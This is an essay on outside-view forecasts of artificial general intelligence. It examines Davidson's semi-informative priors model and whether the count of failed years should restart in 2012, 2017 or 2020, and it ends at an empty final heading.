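# Treating the deep learning era as a new regime in outside-view AGI forecasts

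## Outside-view forecasts and the year from which they count

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Researchers have been trying to build it since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College started the field of artificial intelligence, and nobody has succeeded. Forecasters who start from this record have to decide how much 70 years without AGI should lower the odds for the next ten, and whether to count all 70 years.

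The doubt about which year to count from comes mainly from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, which became the main approach in AI in the 2010s. Failures to reach AGI with the programs of the 1960s may be poor evidence about methods that nobody had then. A forecaster who thinks so can restart the count in, say, 2012, which leaves far fewer failures to include.

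Outside-view forecasts of AGI rest on track records and reference classes (groups of past cases that resemble the one at hand), and leave out any account of how someone would build AGI. The term "outside view" comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The fullest example is Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in March 2021. Davidson imagines a person who goes into isolation in 1956 and receives one short update a year on how much time, labour and computing power has gone into AI research, and whether AGI exists yet. This person has never heard of a chess program or a chatbot and does not know what the experts think. The aim is to work out what chance this person should give AGI by a certain date. Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023), who reviewed models of AI timelines for the research group Epoch AI, reported that their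 team rated Davidson's model highest among the outside-view models.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The simplest forecast for the isolated person uses a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for the sunrise problem. The problem is to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the last n days. Dividing sunrises by days gives 100%, which is absurd after only three mornings. Applied to AGI, the same division gives a zero chance in every future year, because no one has developed it yet.

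Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance p of a sunrise, and took every value of p between 0 and 1 to be equally likely at the outset. For any given p, the chance of n sunrises in a row is p multiplied by itself n times. Averaging that over all values of p gives 1/(n+1). By the same reasoning the chance of n+1 sunrises in a row is 1/(n+2). Dividing the chance of the longer run by the chance of the shorter one gives the chance of one more sunrise after n of them:

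(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an easy way to remember Laplace's rule of succession, which is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then take the proportion of successes.

In the AGI forecast, years without AGI take the place of the sunrises. A trial is one unit of effort that might have produced AGI, here a calendar year. Davidson counted 64 failed trials between 1956 and 2020, so the chance of success on the next one was 1/66, or about 1.5%. The chance of failing 16 more times is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. This gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

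Laplace's rule gives implausibly high probabilities when applied from the start of AI research. In 1956, with no trials yet observed, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten, although people already knew that ambitious research projects almost never succeed in their first year. The result also depends on the unit of time. The chance of AGI in the first decade drops to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if it lasts a month, because the first trial gets 50% whatever its length. The high starting probability also inflates the later forecast. Under the rule, the run of failures is the only reason for scepticism, so starting with a more sensible probability brings the forecast for 2036 below 20%.

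The forecaster Nuño Sempere defended Laplace's rule on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Davidson had invited comments on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021). Sempere pointed out that the Dartmouth organisers were themselves wildly hopeful, proposing that ten people could make a significant advance in two months. He added that the choice of unit stops mattering after some decades. Davidson accepted both points in part. He agreed that the optimism of 1956 is some reason for a high starting chance, but thought 50% was still too high, because even a list of the quickest and most dramatic technical advances, which left out failed projects, gave an average wait of more than 50 years.

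Davidson's more telling answer was to allow for the possibility that AGI is impossible. If a forecaster starts with 20% on impossibility and 80% on Laplace's rule, 64 failures are so unlikely under the rule that the weight on impossibility climbs above 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls below 2%. If the starting chance of success is 1/100 instead of Laplace's 1/2, the forecast is 6.3%. The forecaster who starts out more optimistic therefore ends up more pessimistic, which makes it hard to defend Laplace's rule as a neutral default.

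### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept Laplace's machinery and turned its fixed assumptions into inputs that a forecaster can choose:

- The first-trial probability, written 1/N, is the chance given to success on the first trial, before anyone has seen a failure. In Laplace's rule N is 2.
- The number of virtual successes sets how stubbornly the forecaster holds to that first estimate as failures pile up.
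- The starting year is the year from which failures count. Davidson calls it the regime start-time. A regime is a period within which the chance of success per trial has one unknown value, and failures from before it tell the forecaster very little about that value.
- The trial definition says what counts as one attempt. It can be a calendar year, or a 1% rise in the research labour or the computing power that has gone into AI.

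If the chance of success on the first trial is 1/N and v is the number of virtual successes, the chance on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). Davidson chose v by judging which reactions to failure look sensible. If someone starts at 1/100 a year and v is 0.1, 50 years of failure lower the estimate to 1/600, although 50 failures wouldn't greatly surprise a person who expected a long wait. If v is 10, even 100 years of failure lower it only to 1/110, which is too small a change. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly used 1.

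With one virtual success the formula becomes very simple. After n failures, the chance on the next trial is

1 / (N + n)

so every failure adds one to the denominator. The chance of failing m more times is a product that cancels in the same way as before, and the chance of success within m more trials is

1 − (N + n − 1) / (N + n + m − 1)

If N is 300 and there have been 64 failures, the probability of success in the remaining 16 years is 1 − 363/379, or 4.2%, which matches the figure in Davidson's table. A forecaster who chooses a given N initially assigns a 50% probability to success within the first N − 1 trials.

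The formula also gives the chance of AGI in the next ten years. The table below shows Davidson's results for 2036 as seen from the end of 2020, followed by the chance of AGI in ten years of work with no failures counted and with 70.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 | Ten years, no failures counted | Ten years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 91% | 12% |
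| 1/100 | 8.9% | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure sharply lower Laplace's forecast but barely change that of someone who started at 1/1000. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is a weak argument for a very low forecast. Anyone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 at 1% does so because of what they believed about its difficulty before the count began. The failures do limit optimistic forecasts. In a footnote to the Open Philanthropy edition, Davidson notes that they cap the 2036 probability at about 20%, however easy AGI looked at the start.

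The starting year therefore matters most to people who assign a high first-trial probability. Davidson found that with a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving the starting year from 1956 to 2000 raises the forecast only from 4.2% to 4.8%.

The count could also start long before 1956, for example in 5000 BC, because people have tried to automate their work since antiquity. If every year counts equally, that start date adds almost 7,000 failures and lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%, whatever the first-trial probability. Davidson objects that a year in the Bronze Age should count for less than a year in the twentieth century. Weighting each year by population, economic growth or technical progress makes the whole period before 1956 equivalent to between 139 and 220 modern trials.

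The formula depends only on the sum N + n, so moving old failures from n to N does not change the forecast. A forecaster who starts in 5000 BC at 1/100 and counts 139 early trials makes the same forecast in 1956 as one who starts that year at 1/239. Early failures that are dropped from the count at a restart may therefore still influence the forecast through the choice of N.

### Choosing the first-trial probability

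Davidson sets N by taking a reference class, judging how often its members succeed within some period, and solving for the value that gives the same frequency. Davidson considers the most informative class to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build, and lists 11 that succeeded, with a median time to completion of 75 years. Because a list of successes overstates the odds, Davidson adjusts for this and settles on a cautious estimate of 25% within a century, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. An optimistic estimate of 50% within 50 years gives 1/50. A first-trial probability below 1/3000 would give such a field less than about a 3% chance of success in a hundred years of sustained effort, which Davidson finds hard to defend.

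Other classes mostly set upper limits. Scientific fields were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies in 2020, and it would be strange to expect many of them within a decade, so Davidson stays below 1/100. Developments that transformed work and society have been very rare. Davidson assumes there have been two, allows for the faster technical progress of recent times, and gets an upper limit of 1/130. The best data are on notable mathematical conjectures. The research project AI Impacts found that an open conjecture has roughly a 1/170 chance of being resolved in the next year of work. But proving a theorem is not much like building AGI, and Davidson gives this class the least weight.

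From these arguments, Davidson estimates a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the best single guess. Davidson calls each argument fairly weak and says that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three in either direction, perhaps more. The Open Philanthropy edition lists quite different reference classes suggested by the academics who reviewed the work, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and cheap gold from lead, hard business problems, and the time from first conceiving a technology to building it, as with computers from Babbage to Turing. Nobody seems to have worked out what N these classes would imply. The soft evidence for N is the weakest part of the framework, because N affects the result more than any other input.

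Sempere raised a subtler worry, that the procedure counts the same evidence twice. People call AGI "highly ambitious" partly because 65 years of work had not produced it. If that description lowers the first-trial probability, the 65 failures lower the forecast once through that probability and again when the procedure updates on them. Davidson replied that AGI would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, since it would automate nearly all labour, but conceded that hindsight may have made the preferred range too conservative. A restart would not fix this, because it removes the old failures from n but not any influence they had on N.

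In Davidson's 2021 analysis, counting trials in calendar years from 1956, with N at 300, gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson's overall central estimate was 8%, because counting trials by research labour or computing power, both of which were growing fast, gives higher numbers. That estimate put an initial 30% weight on each of the three trial definitions and 10% on AGI being impossible. Davidson's low and high estimates were 1% and 18%. Davidson also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025, a condition that has since been met. Neither the 8% nor the 4.6% accounts for what AI systems can do, and Davidson offered the forecast as a starting point for people who would then consider those capabilities.

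### Does the chance stay constant?

The most common objection to the framework is that research does not work like repeated throws of a die, because each year's work builds on the last. AGI would presumably come in stages, and nobody could have finished it in 1957. Yet the formula gives the first year after the start the highest chance of success and each later year a lower one. Davidson concedes that the assumption of independent trials is "not literally true" and offers several answers.

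One of them uses the starting year. If the field had a negligible chance of success in its first decade, the forecaster can start counting in 1966. Davidson admits this is crude, because the real chance would have risen gradually rather than jumped in a single year.

A more careful repair is to model AGI as requiring several independent tasks, each with its own first-trial probability and its own run of failures. Davidson built such models and tuned them to give the same chance of AGI in the first hundred years as the simple formula. In these models the annual chance starts very low, rises above the simple formula's after 25 to 50 years, and then declines slowly. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the simple formula gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. The chance rises to 5.4% with two tasks and 6.9% with a hundred. If the tasks must be completed one after another, the annual chance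 is even lower in the early years, but after about 50 years it is within a factor of two of the simple formula's.

This agreement depends on the forecaster knowing that AGI is unfinished but not how many tasks remain. For all they know, there is only one. Someone who knew that three independent tasks remained, each unsolved after 64 years of effort, would put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 0.8%, even with Laplace's generous starting chance for each task. But that knowledge would have to come from examining AI research itself, which is not part of the outside view.

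Davidson's general reply is that the forecast depends on the inputs rather than the trial model. The formula can also be read as a curve, drawn up before the effort began, showing how much effort AGI might take. The forecast then depends on three judgements: how hard AGI looked at the outset, how far failure should change that opinion, and how quickly the resources for research will grow. If those stay fixed, Davidson expects another reasonable curve to change the 2036 forecast by less than a factor of two. This holds even in the extreme case where the curve does not decline, so that each year keeps the probability it had at the start. With a starting probability of 1/300, the forecast rises from 4.2% to 5.3%. With 1/100, it rises from 8.9% to 16%, which is close to a factor of two. Davidson tried only a few alternatives and calls the argument inconclusive.

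This is a fairly persuasive defence of the arithmetic. N is uncertain by a factor of ten even within Davidson's preferred range, so a factor-of-two error from the shape of the curve is tolerable. But Davidson makes an exception for models that single out the years from 2020 to 2036 as a time when success is unusually likely or unlikely. Davidson thought it unreasonable to do this from a position of deep uncertainty, and that seems right for the person who went into isolation in 1956. People who believe that deep learning opened a new regime do single out such a period, based on evidence that the isolated person never receives.

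## What it means for deep learning to be a new regime

Davidson's criterion is that a starting year is right if the failure to build AGI before it provides very little evidence about the chance of success after it. A change in the chance of success is not enough, because a forecaster can disregard the earlier failures only if the old chance is no guide to the new one. For example, if deep learning had made each year of research exactly three times as likely to produce AGI, whatever the chance was before, the 56 failures between 1956 and 2012 would still be evidence, equivalent to about 19 failures with deep learning.

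Davidson mostly starts the count in 1956 but considers other years, such as 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy a machine with roughly the processing power of a human brain. None of them marks the arrival of deep learning. Restarting the count for deep learning also uses evidence about AI's methods and achievements, which Davidson deliberately excluded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats Davidson's framework as a check on inside-view models, which start from technical details and may all share the same errors. If a forecaster picks the starting year because deep learning has gone so well, the check may share those errors too.

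### The restart argument

The case for a restart has three steps:

1. Work before deep learning used methods or computing power that could not have produced AGI.
2. Its failure therefore tells us nothing about whether deep learning will produce AGI.
3. Only failures since the change should therefore count.

The argument correctly assumes that a failure is not evidence of how hard AGI is if the failure was certain at any level of difficulty. For example, a team whose computer is a million times too weak will fail whether the problem is fairly hard or extremely hard.

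The claim about computing power is easier to make precise. Davidson considers the hypothesis that the first AGI will need at least as much processing power as a human brain, and that its developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to find its faults. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a colleague's median estimate for the brain, that comes to about 10²¹ operations. If the hypothesis is right, no project that used less could have produced AGI, and the regime can't have started before someone used that much. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 300 times as much. Davidson calls such hypotheses highly speculative and admits that they depart somewhat from the spirit of the outside view. They also tie the start of the regime to hardware, so the same threshold would apply even if the whole field had stayed with hand-written rules.

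The claim about methods is harder to support. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a 2025 debate between Tsvi and Abram, two writers on AI risk, about how soon AI will surpass people. Abram argues that the choice of method has historically mattered less than doing it well. Abram thinks genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a process like natural selection, do about as well as deep learning if they get similar ingenuity and processing power. Abram gives no measurements and limits the claim to machine learning, so hand-written rules may still have been hopeless. But if Abram is right, some older methods failed mostly because they got too little computing power and work.

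A deeper problem with the first step is that we believe the early methods could not have worked partly because they didn't. In 1956 nobody knew how much computing power AGI would take, and it was a serious possibility that a clever program on a small machine would be enough. Decades of failure have nearly ruled that out. The possibilities that failure rules out are the ones in which AGI is easy, and in those deep learning would probably have succeeded quickly too. To account for this, someone who restarts in the 2010s would have to choose a lower first-trial probability than the one that seemed reasonable in 1956.

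### Lost keys and failed drugs

The second step is the claim that one method's failure is no evidence about whether another will succeed. Whether that is true depends on why the first method failed, as two simple cases show.

Suppose someone has lost their keys and thinks there is a 40% chance they are in the kitchen, 20% in the garage and 40% somewhere else. They search the kitchen thoroughly and find nothing. The chance that the keys are in the garage rises to 33%, because the garage had 20 of the remaining 60 percentage points. If the kitchen and garage had been the only possibilities, the keys would now certainly be in the garage. The hours spent in the kitchen are no reason to expect a long search in the garage. A full restart would be slightly too pessimistic here, since it would leave the garage at 20%.

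In AI, "somewhere else" covers methods nobody has invented and the possibility that AGI can't be built at all. The failure of hand-written rules makes deep learning more likely to be the route to AGI, but it also raises the probability of these alternatives in the same proportion.

Suppose a company has tested 20 compounds against a disease without success and turns to a new family of compounds. Before testing, the company thought the disease was equally likely to be tractable, with each compound having a 1 in 10 chance of working, or stubborn, with each having a 1 in 100 chance. This gave each compound a 5.5% chance overall. Twenty failures in a row are almost seven times as likely if the disease is stubborn, so the probability that it is tractable falls from 50% to 13%. If a stubborn disease is as hard to treat with the new family as with the old one, the first new compound has only a 2.2%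 chance of working. If the company restarted its count of failures with the new family, it would go back to an estimate of 5.5%, which is about two and a half times too high.

AI research resembles both cases. Early programs that failed because their computers were too small are like the search of the kitchen. But the goal has stayed the same since 1956, and some of what makes it hard probably applies to every method. Tsvi thinks that general intelligence requires several algorithmic ideas, that people find such ideas slowly, and that there is no strong evidence that we have most of them. If so, the slow progress of earlier decades is relevant to deep learning too.

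The search for a way to turn lead into gold also shows both effects. Davidson would give that project a much earlier starting year than AI. Physicists have since made tiny amounts of gold from other metals, with methods unavailable to alchemists. The alchemists' failures were therefore a poor guide to whether it was possible, though a better guide to whether anyone would do it cheaply, which no one yet can.

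A commenter on Epoch AI's explanation of the framework rejected the link between trials altogether, objecting that no clear "first trial" exists and that its probability has no bearing on later trials. On that view, neither the failures of the 1970s nor last year's count as evidence, and the framework can't produce a forecast for any starting year.

The third step of the restart argument is also too strong. Even if the old failures are irrelevant to deep learning, they still count against the methods that failed, and AGI could come from one of those methods or from a combination. The restart also leaves open how likely deep learning is to work. Abram recalls privately putting the chance at 50% in 2016, and calls a paradigm "right" if it is adequate to the task given reasonable time, talent and resources. An inadequate paradigm won't produce AGI however many years it gets, so each year without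 AGI should lower a forecaster's confidence in deep learning. Abram accepts this, saying that a lack of dramatic results by about 2030 would be some evidence against it.

### What people mean by a new regime

People who say deep learning changed everything may mean that a given amount of research now has a different chance of producing AGI, that more research happens each year, that a new method has appeared, or that AGI looks closer. Only the first of these calls for a restart.

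Growth in effort doesn't by itself require a new regime. Someone who buys ten lottery tickets a week instead of one is more likely to win in any given week, but each ticket has the same chance as before, and the old losing tickets are still evidence about the odds. In the same way, a forecaster can account for more researchers or larger computers by counting more trials per year, with the count still running from 1956. Davidson treated ancient history similarly, giving slow centuries less weight. Changes in effort can also lower the annual chance without a new regime. Abram expects it to drop steeply after about 2030 if superhuman AI hasn't arrived, largely because spending on computing can't keep growing at its present pace.

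However, effort and success are not completely separate. Davidson points out that the rapid growth in the number of AI researchers is a sign that earlier research went well, and that the framework does not account for this.

New methods are too common to justify a restart by themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog post, lists the landmarks on the way to today's large language models:

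- neural networks in the 1950s
- the multi-layer perceptron, an early network with several layers, in 1967
- modern deep learning in 2010
- the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017
- chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022
- models that reason step by step before answering in 2024

Someone who restarted the count at every landmark would now be counting from 2024, with only about two years of failure to build AGI to learn from. More landmarks are probably coming. The post estimates when using Lindy's law, the rule that something of unknown lifespan should be expected to last about as long again as it already has. Nine years after the transformer, this suggests about nine more years until an equally important advance, with a 25% chance of one within three years. For an advance as large as deep learning itself, it suggests about sixteen more years, with a 25% chance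 of one within five.

Astral Codex Ten also expects that when language models stop improving, another method will take over and progress will continue at the same rate. Tsvi describes something similar in the history of transport. Vehicles kept getting more powerful, but each new stage needed other technologies rather than more horses on a carriage. Tsvi takes this as a warning against expecting any one set of ideas to lead all the way to AGI. The same history is an equally good reason not to treat each new set of ideas as the start of a new track record.

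The impression that AGI is close is a different kind of evidence, and a forecaster can use it without discarding the earlier years of research. The forecaster can start from the outside-view probability and raise it because of what current systems can do, which is how Davidson meant people to use it. A forecaster who also moves the starting year because of those systems counts the same evidence twice.

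Even if deep learning turns out to be part of AGI, it doesn't follow that AGI is close. Tsvi compares learning this to discovering that AGI will be a computer program. That discovery was real progress for anyone who didn't yet understand computation, but it left almost everything about the program undecided.

### Was the earlier period preparation?

Neural networks go back to the 1950s. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each connection in a network to reduce its errors, came into wide use in the 1980s. Deep learning therefore grew out of work done in the years that a restart would discard.

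Astral Codex Ten pictures the history of AI as an evolutionary tree and considers how recent an ancestor AGI will share with today's language models. It predicts that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus usually think the field went wrong later, with language models. When the regime began depends on how it is defined. If it is "neural networks", it began in the 1950s, about where Davidson starts, so there is no need for a later start date. If it is "deep learning" or "transformers", the record is much shorter. But the choice of label can't determine which failures are informative.

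Continuity with earlier research gives one reason for a restart. If the early decades were preparation, nobody could have finished AGI during them, so the fact that nobody did isn't evidence of how hard the remaining work is. Those years don't count as failed attempts, just as the months spent on a house's foundations aren't failed attempts to finish the house.

But the time researchers spent laying the foundations of deep learning is still evidence about how fast they make progress. More than 50 years passed between the first neural networks and modern deep learning. If AGI needs another advance of that size, this is one of the few measurements we have of how long such an advance takes, and restarting the forecast's clock at the deep learning era ignores it. Davidson's models of AGI as a set of separate tasks also ignore it, because they treat the difficulty of each task as independent of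 the others. Even if researchers had completed 997 of 1,000 tasks, how easy or hard those had been would not affect the models' estimates for the last three. Davidson calls this assumption fairly unrealistic. The difficulties of tasks within a single field are probably correlated, so slow progress on the early ones is a reason to expect slow progress later.

Because preparation builds up gradually, continuity is a good reason to give the early years less weight, but not to reset the count to zero in a particular year.

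Forecasters who start counting in 1956 can't object to restarts in principle, because 1956 is itself a restart. Davidson notes that philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols around 1650. If every year since then counts equally and the first-trial probability is 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, is 3.3%, compared with 8.9% if the count starts in 1956. But a restart in the 2010s discards half a century of work by professional researchers, in a field that had AGI among its central aims from the beginning. A forecaster who counts research effort loses almost nothing by starting in 1956, because there were no AI researchers or digital computers before 1940.

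## The cases for starting in 2012, 2017 or 2020

The main candidates for restarting the count with deep learning are 2012, when the deep network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest; 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer; and 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3. Davidson's own late option, 2000, is based on the price of hardware rather than on a new method.

For some forecasts the starting year is obvious. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of the Gherkin, a London tower completed in 2003. A forecaster estimating the chance that it collapses next year ignores the years before 2003, when there was no tower to collapse. The post recommends starting the count when the event becomes significantly more likely. The starting year is harder to choose for AGI, because no known date separates the years when AGI was impossible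 from the years when it was possible, and failures from a time of lower odds can still be informative.

Three questions help in judging a candidate year:

- Were people already trying to build general systems in this way before it? If so, their failures belong in the count.
- Would attempts before that year have failed even if AGI is fairly easy? Only then are the failures uninformative.
- Could someone have named the year at the time? If people can pick it out only in hindsight, they may be choosing it because of the successes that followed.

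### 2000: enough hardware

Davidson estimates that 2000 was the first year when $1 billion could buy hardware as powerful as a human brain. People were trying to build general systems before then, but if AGI requires that much processing power, their machines were not powerful enough.

None of the deep learning dates has as clear a justification as starting when computers reached the brain's computing power. But AGI may not need that much power. If a well-designed program could manage with much less, the failures of the 1980s and 1990s count as evidence.

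The date also depends on whether computing power counts once it can be bought or only once it has been used. A billion dollars would have bought such a machine in 2000, but no AI project was spending anything like that. Davidson's other hardware threshold, the 10²¹ operations for running and debugging a brain-sized system, is met only when someone has used that much computing power. In the dataset behind *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), an Epoch AI study of the computing power used to train notable systems, the record-setting training runs passed 10²¹ operations around 2016. The same estimate of the brain therefore gives starting years about 16 years apart.

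Hardware dates have the advantage that people can work them out beforehand by extrapolating prices. Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* credits pioneers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec with doing this decades earlier. They expected computing to be cheap enough for insect-level prototypes in the 2010s and for the first sub-human systems in the 2020s.

Davidson's central forecast gives 15% of the weight to a 2000 start and 85% to a 1956 start, while the high-end forecast gives 80% to 2000. When measuring effort in computing power, Davidson gives a late start half the weight, because the hardware hypothesis is more plausible if computing power drives progress.

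### 2012: AlexNet

In September 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. Their network, AlexNet, had eight layers and 60 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. According to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), the number of parameters was ultimately more important than the number of layers. The team trained AlexNet on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. AlexNet cut the error rate by about ten percentage points and, according to *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), inspired many similar systems. Until then, vision researchers had mostly designed by hand the features that a program should look for. Afterwards, they increasingly used deep networks that learned the features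 from examples.

People who count from 2012 expect AGI to come from large networks that learn from data on fast parallel chips. Hardly anyone worked that way before, so on this view the earlier decades were mostly attempts at a different approach.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* puts the start of the deep learning era in 2010 instead, because earlier systems already had AlexNet's main features:

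- **Size and depth.** By 2009 researchers had trained a network with 100 million parameters, and in 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues built one with up to nine hidden layers.
- **GPUs.** Researchers explained in 2005 how useful these chips would be for machine learning, and by 2006 they were training image-recognition networks on them.
- **Performance.** Cireşan's networks clearly beat earlier results on handwritten digits. In 2010 a neural language model by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues beat all its competitors on a test that used text from the *Wall Street Journal*.
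- **Speech recognition.** The organisers of a 2009 workshop suggested that the field would need deep networks to overcome its problems. By 2012 four leading speech laboratories had jointly endorsed the approach.

The study accepts that the date is debatable, and its results are the same if the era starts in 2012. Two extra years without AGI would hardly change a forecast either. The evidence for 2010 matters more than the choice between the two dates, because it shows a gradual change that reached speech, language and vision at different times. Some of that change came much earlier, in the late 1980s, when researchers built LeNet, a neural network for reading handwritten digits. Banks later used such systems in cash machines to read cheques.

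AlexNet only labeled images, and most deep learning systems of the next few years were just as narrow. It would be odd to count 2013 as an attempt at AGI because of them. Some people also wanted to build general systems that learn before 2012. *The Scaling Exponent Hypothesis* quotes a prediction that Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, made at the end of 2011. Legg expected "an impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all essentially learned rather than programmed. The year 2012 therefore doesn't mark the beginning of this ambition or of a large effort to achieve it.

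Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that people in the 1990s had good ideas but lacked the computers to demonstrate them convincingly. That is a fair reason to discount the failures of neural networks in the 1990s, but it also applies to the first several years after 2012. If the computers of the 1990s were too small for AGI, AlexNet's two GPUs and the machines of the next several years probably were too.

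An observer in 2012 could have seen that deep learning was about to transform speech and image recognition, and the four speech laboratories had seen it in their own field. Claiming that the search for AGI had started afresh would have been much bolder.

### 2017: the transformer

The transformer is a neural network that interprets each word using the words around it, and learns how much weight to give each of them. During training it processes all the words in parallel instead of one after another, which suits GPUs. The Google team that invented it used it for translation. Other researchers then found that the same design, with small changes, could write text, recognise images and handle sound. Before the transformer, researchers generally used one kind of network for images and another for language.

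*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) divides the history of AI since 1943 into five eras and begins the latest with the transformer. The argument for counting from 2017 is that AGI has to handle every kind of cognitive task, so a design that can learn many of them is a more plausible route than several specialised ones. If the networks of 2012 to 2017 were specialised tools, their failure to become AGI is weak evidence about whether a general design could.

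However, people were already trying to build general systems with deep networks before 2017. In 2013, for example, DeepMind trained the same network architecture to play seven Atari games. A count that begins in 2017 leaves out these earlier failures to reach AGI with deep learning.

Leaving out the years before 2017 would be right if AGI needs the transformer or something equally good. Gwern gives a reason to doubt that it does. Very simple networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, do surprisingly well on many tasks once they are large enough. Gwern also considers GPT-3 an old and flawed version of the transformer, far from the best possible one. If size matters that much more than design, the networks before 2017 failed mainly because they were small. A defender of the 2017 start date could answer that the transformer made it practical to train such large networks.

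Of the three deep learning dates, 2017 would have been the hardest to recognize as a starting point at the time. Patel suggested to Sutskever that the transformer did not become famous immediately, and that researchers adopted it as it proved itself with more computing power. Sutskever agreed, and recalled that no experiment in the original paper used more than 64 GPUs. A forecaster in 2018 had little reason to restart the count from 2017. The year looks like a turning point now because of what people later built with the transformer, above all GPT-3.

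### 2020: GPT-3 and the scaling laws

GPT-3 is a transformer with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its 2019 predecessor. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in text from the internet, but users could get it to do arithmetic, translate or unscramble anagrams by typing a few examples before their request.

Earlier in 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published scaling laws for language models. They measured the loss, a score of how badly a model predicts the next word, and found that it falls smoothly as the number of parameters P grows:

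loss ∝ P^(−0.076)

With this exponent, ten times as many parameters lower the loss by about 16%, provided that data and computing power keep pace. Similar laws hold for data and for computing power. GPT-3 tested whether the trend would continue at a much larger size, and it did. Developers could now estimate how much better a larger model would predict text before they paid for it, but they couldn't infer from that estimate what the model would be able to do. Gwern's essay leaves open how to predict which abilities will appear at which size.

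Gwern took these results as evidence for the scaling hypothesis, an old idea among a few neural network researchers. It holds that intelligence needs only simple units and simple learning rules, applied to varied experience on an enormous scale. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million to train, which left room for far larger models. Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an "age of research", when people tried many ideas, and 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling", give or take some years. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest, whereas research might produce nothing.

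The argument for starting in 2020 is that from then on companies spent heavily on ever larger versions of one general model, some of them openly aiming to reach AGI. A year of that work looks more like a trial in Davidson's sense than a year of improving image labeling does.

Of the deep learning start dates, 2020 is the easiest to defend against the objection that people were already trying, because very few had tried to reach general intelligence by enlarging a single model before then. But OpenAI had used the same method for GPT-3's two predecessors, so the attempt began a little before 2020.

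It is much less clear that attempts before 2020 had to fail. They had to if AGI requires a training run at least as large as GPT-3's. But GPT-3 wasn't AGI, and if AGI requires a run a thousand times larger, attempts in 2021 and 2022 were as certain to fail as those in 2019, so the argument from scale would put the start later than 2020. Sutskever also doubts that another hundredfold increase would transform everything, so more scale may not be what was missing.

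Soon after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, Gwern wrote that the deep learning revolution had begun. In the same essay, Gwern complained that researchers had shown remarkably little interest in GPT-3 and predicted that few organisations would change their plans. In 2022, Gwern described critics who now dismissed the gains from scaling as obvious, while several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3. So an attentive observer could have chosen 2020 as the starting year at the time, though most experts did not. One correct call is limited evidence, because enthusiasts often announce revolutions and a fair test would also count the years they got wrong.

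### Who uses these dates

Most of the people who divide the history of AI at these years have had other purposes than counting failures to build AGI.

| Year | Who uses it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1956, with some weight on 2000 | Davidson | Counting failures to build AGI |
| 2010 | *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* | Comparing growth in training compute before and after |
| 2010 and 2017 | Astral Codex Ten | Estimating the wait for the next comparable advance |
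| 2012 | Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI, in 2018 | Measuring growth in training compute |
| 2012 and 2017 | Baciak and colleagues | Dividing the history of AI into eras |
| 2012 and 2020 | Sutskever, speaking to Patel | Describing how researchers worked |

A starting year can suit one purpose and not another. To measure growth in computing power, a researcher needs the year when the growth rate changed, but that change doesn't make earlier failures uninformative about AGI.

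Among these, only Davidson counts failures to build AGI, mostly starting the count in 1956. Later surveys still use Davidson's forecast as their example of the outside view. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites its central estimate, and the RAND Corporation's 2026 review of forecasting methods uses its model. Restarting the count in 2012, 2017 or 2020 is therefore more an informal objection to the standard forecast than a rival forecast with its own method.

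### Why stop at 2020?

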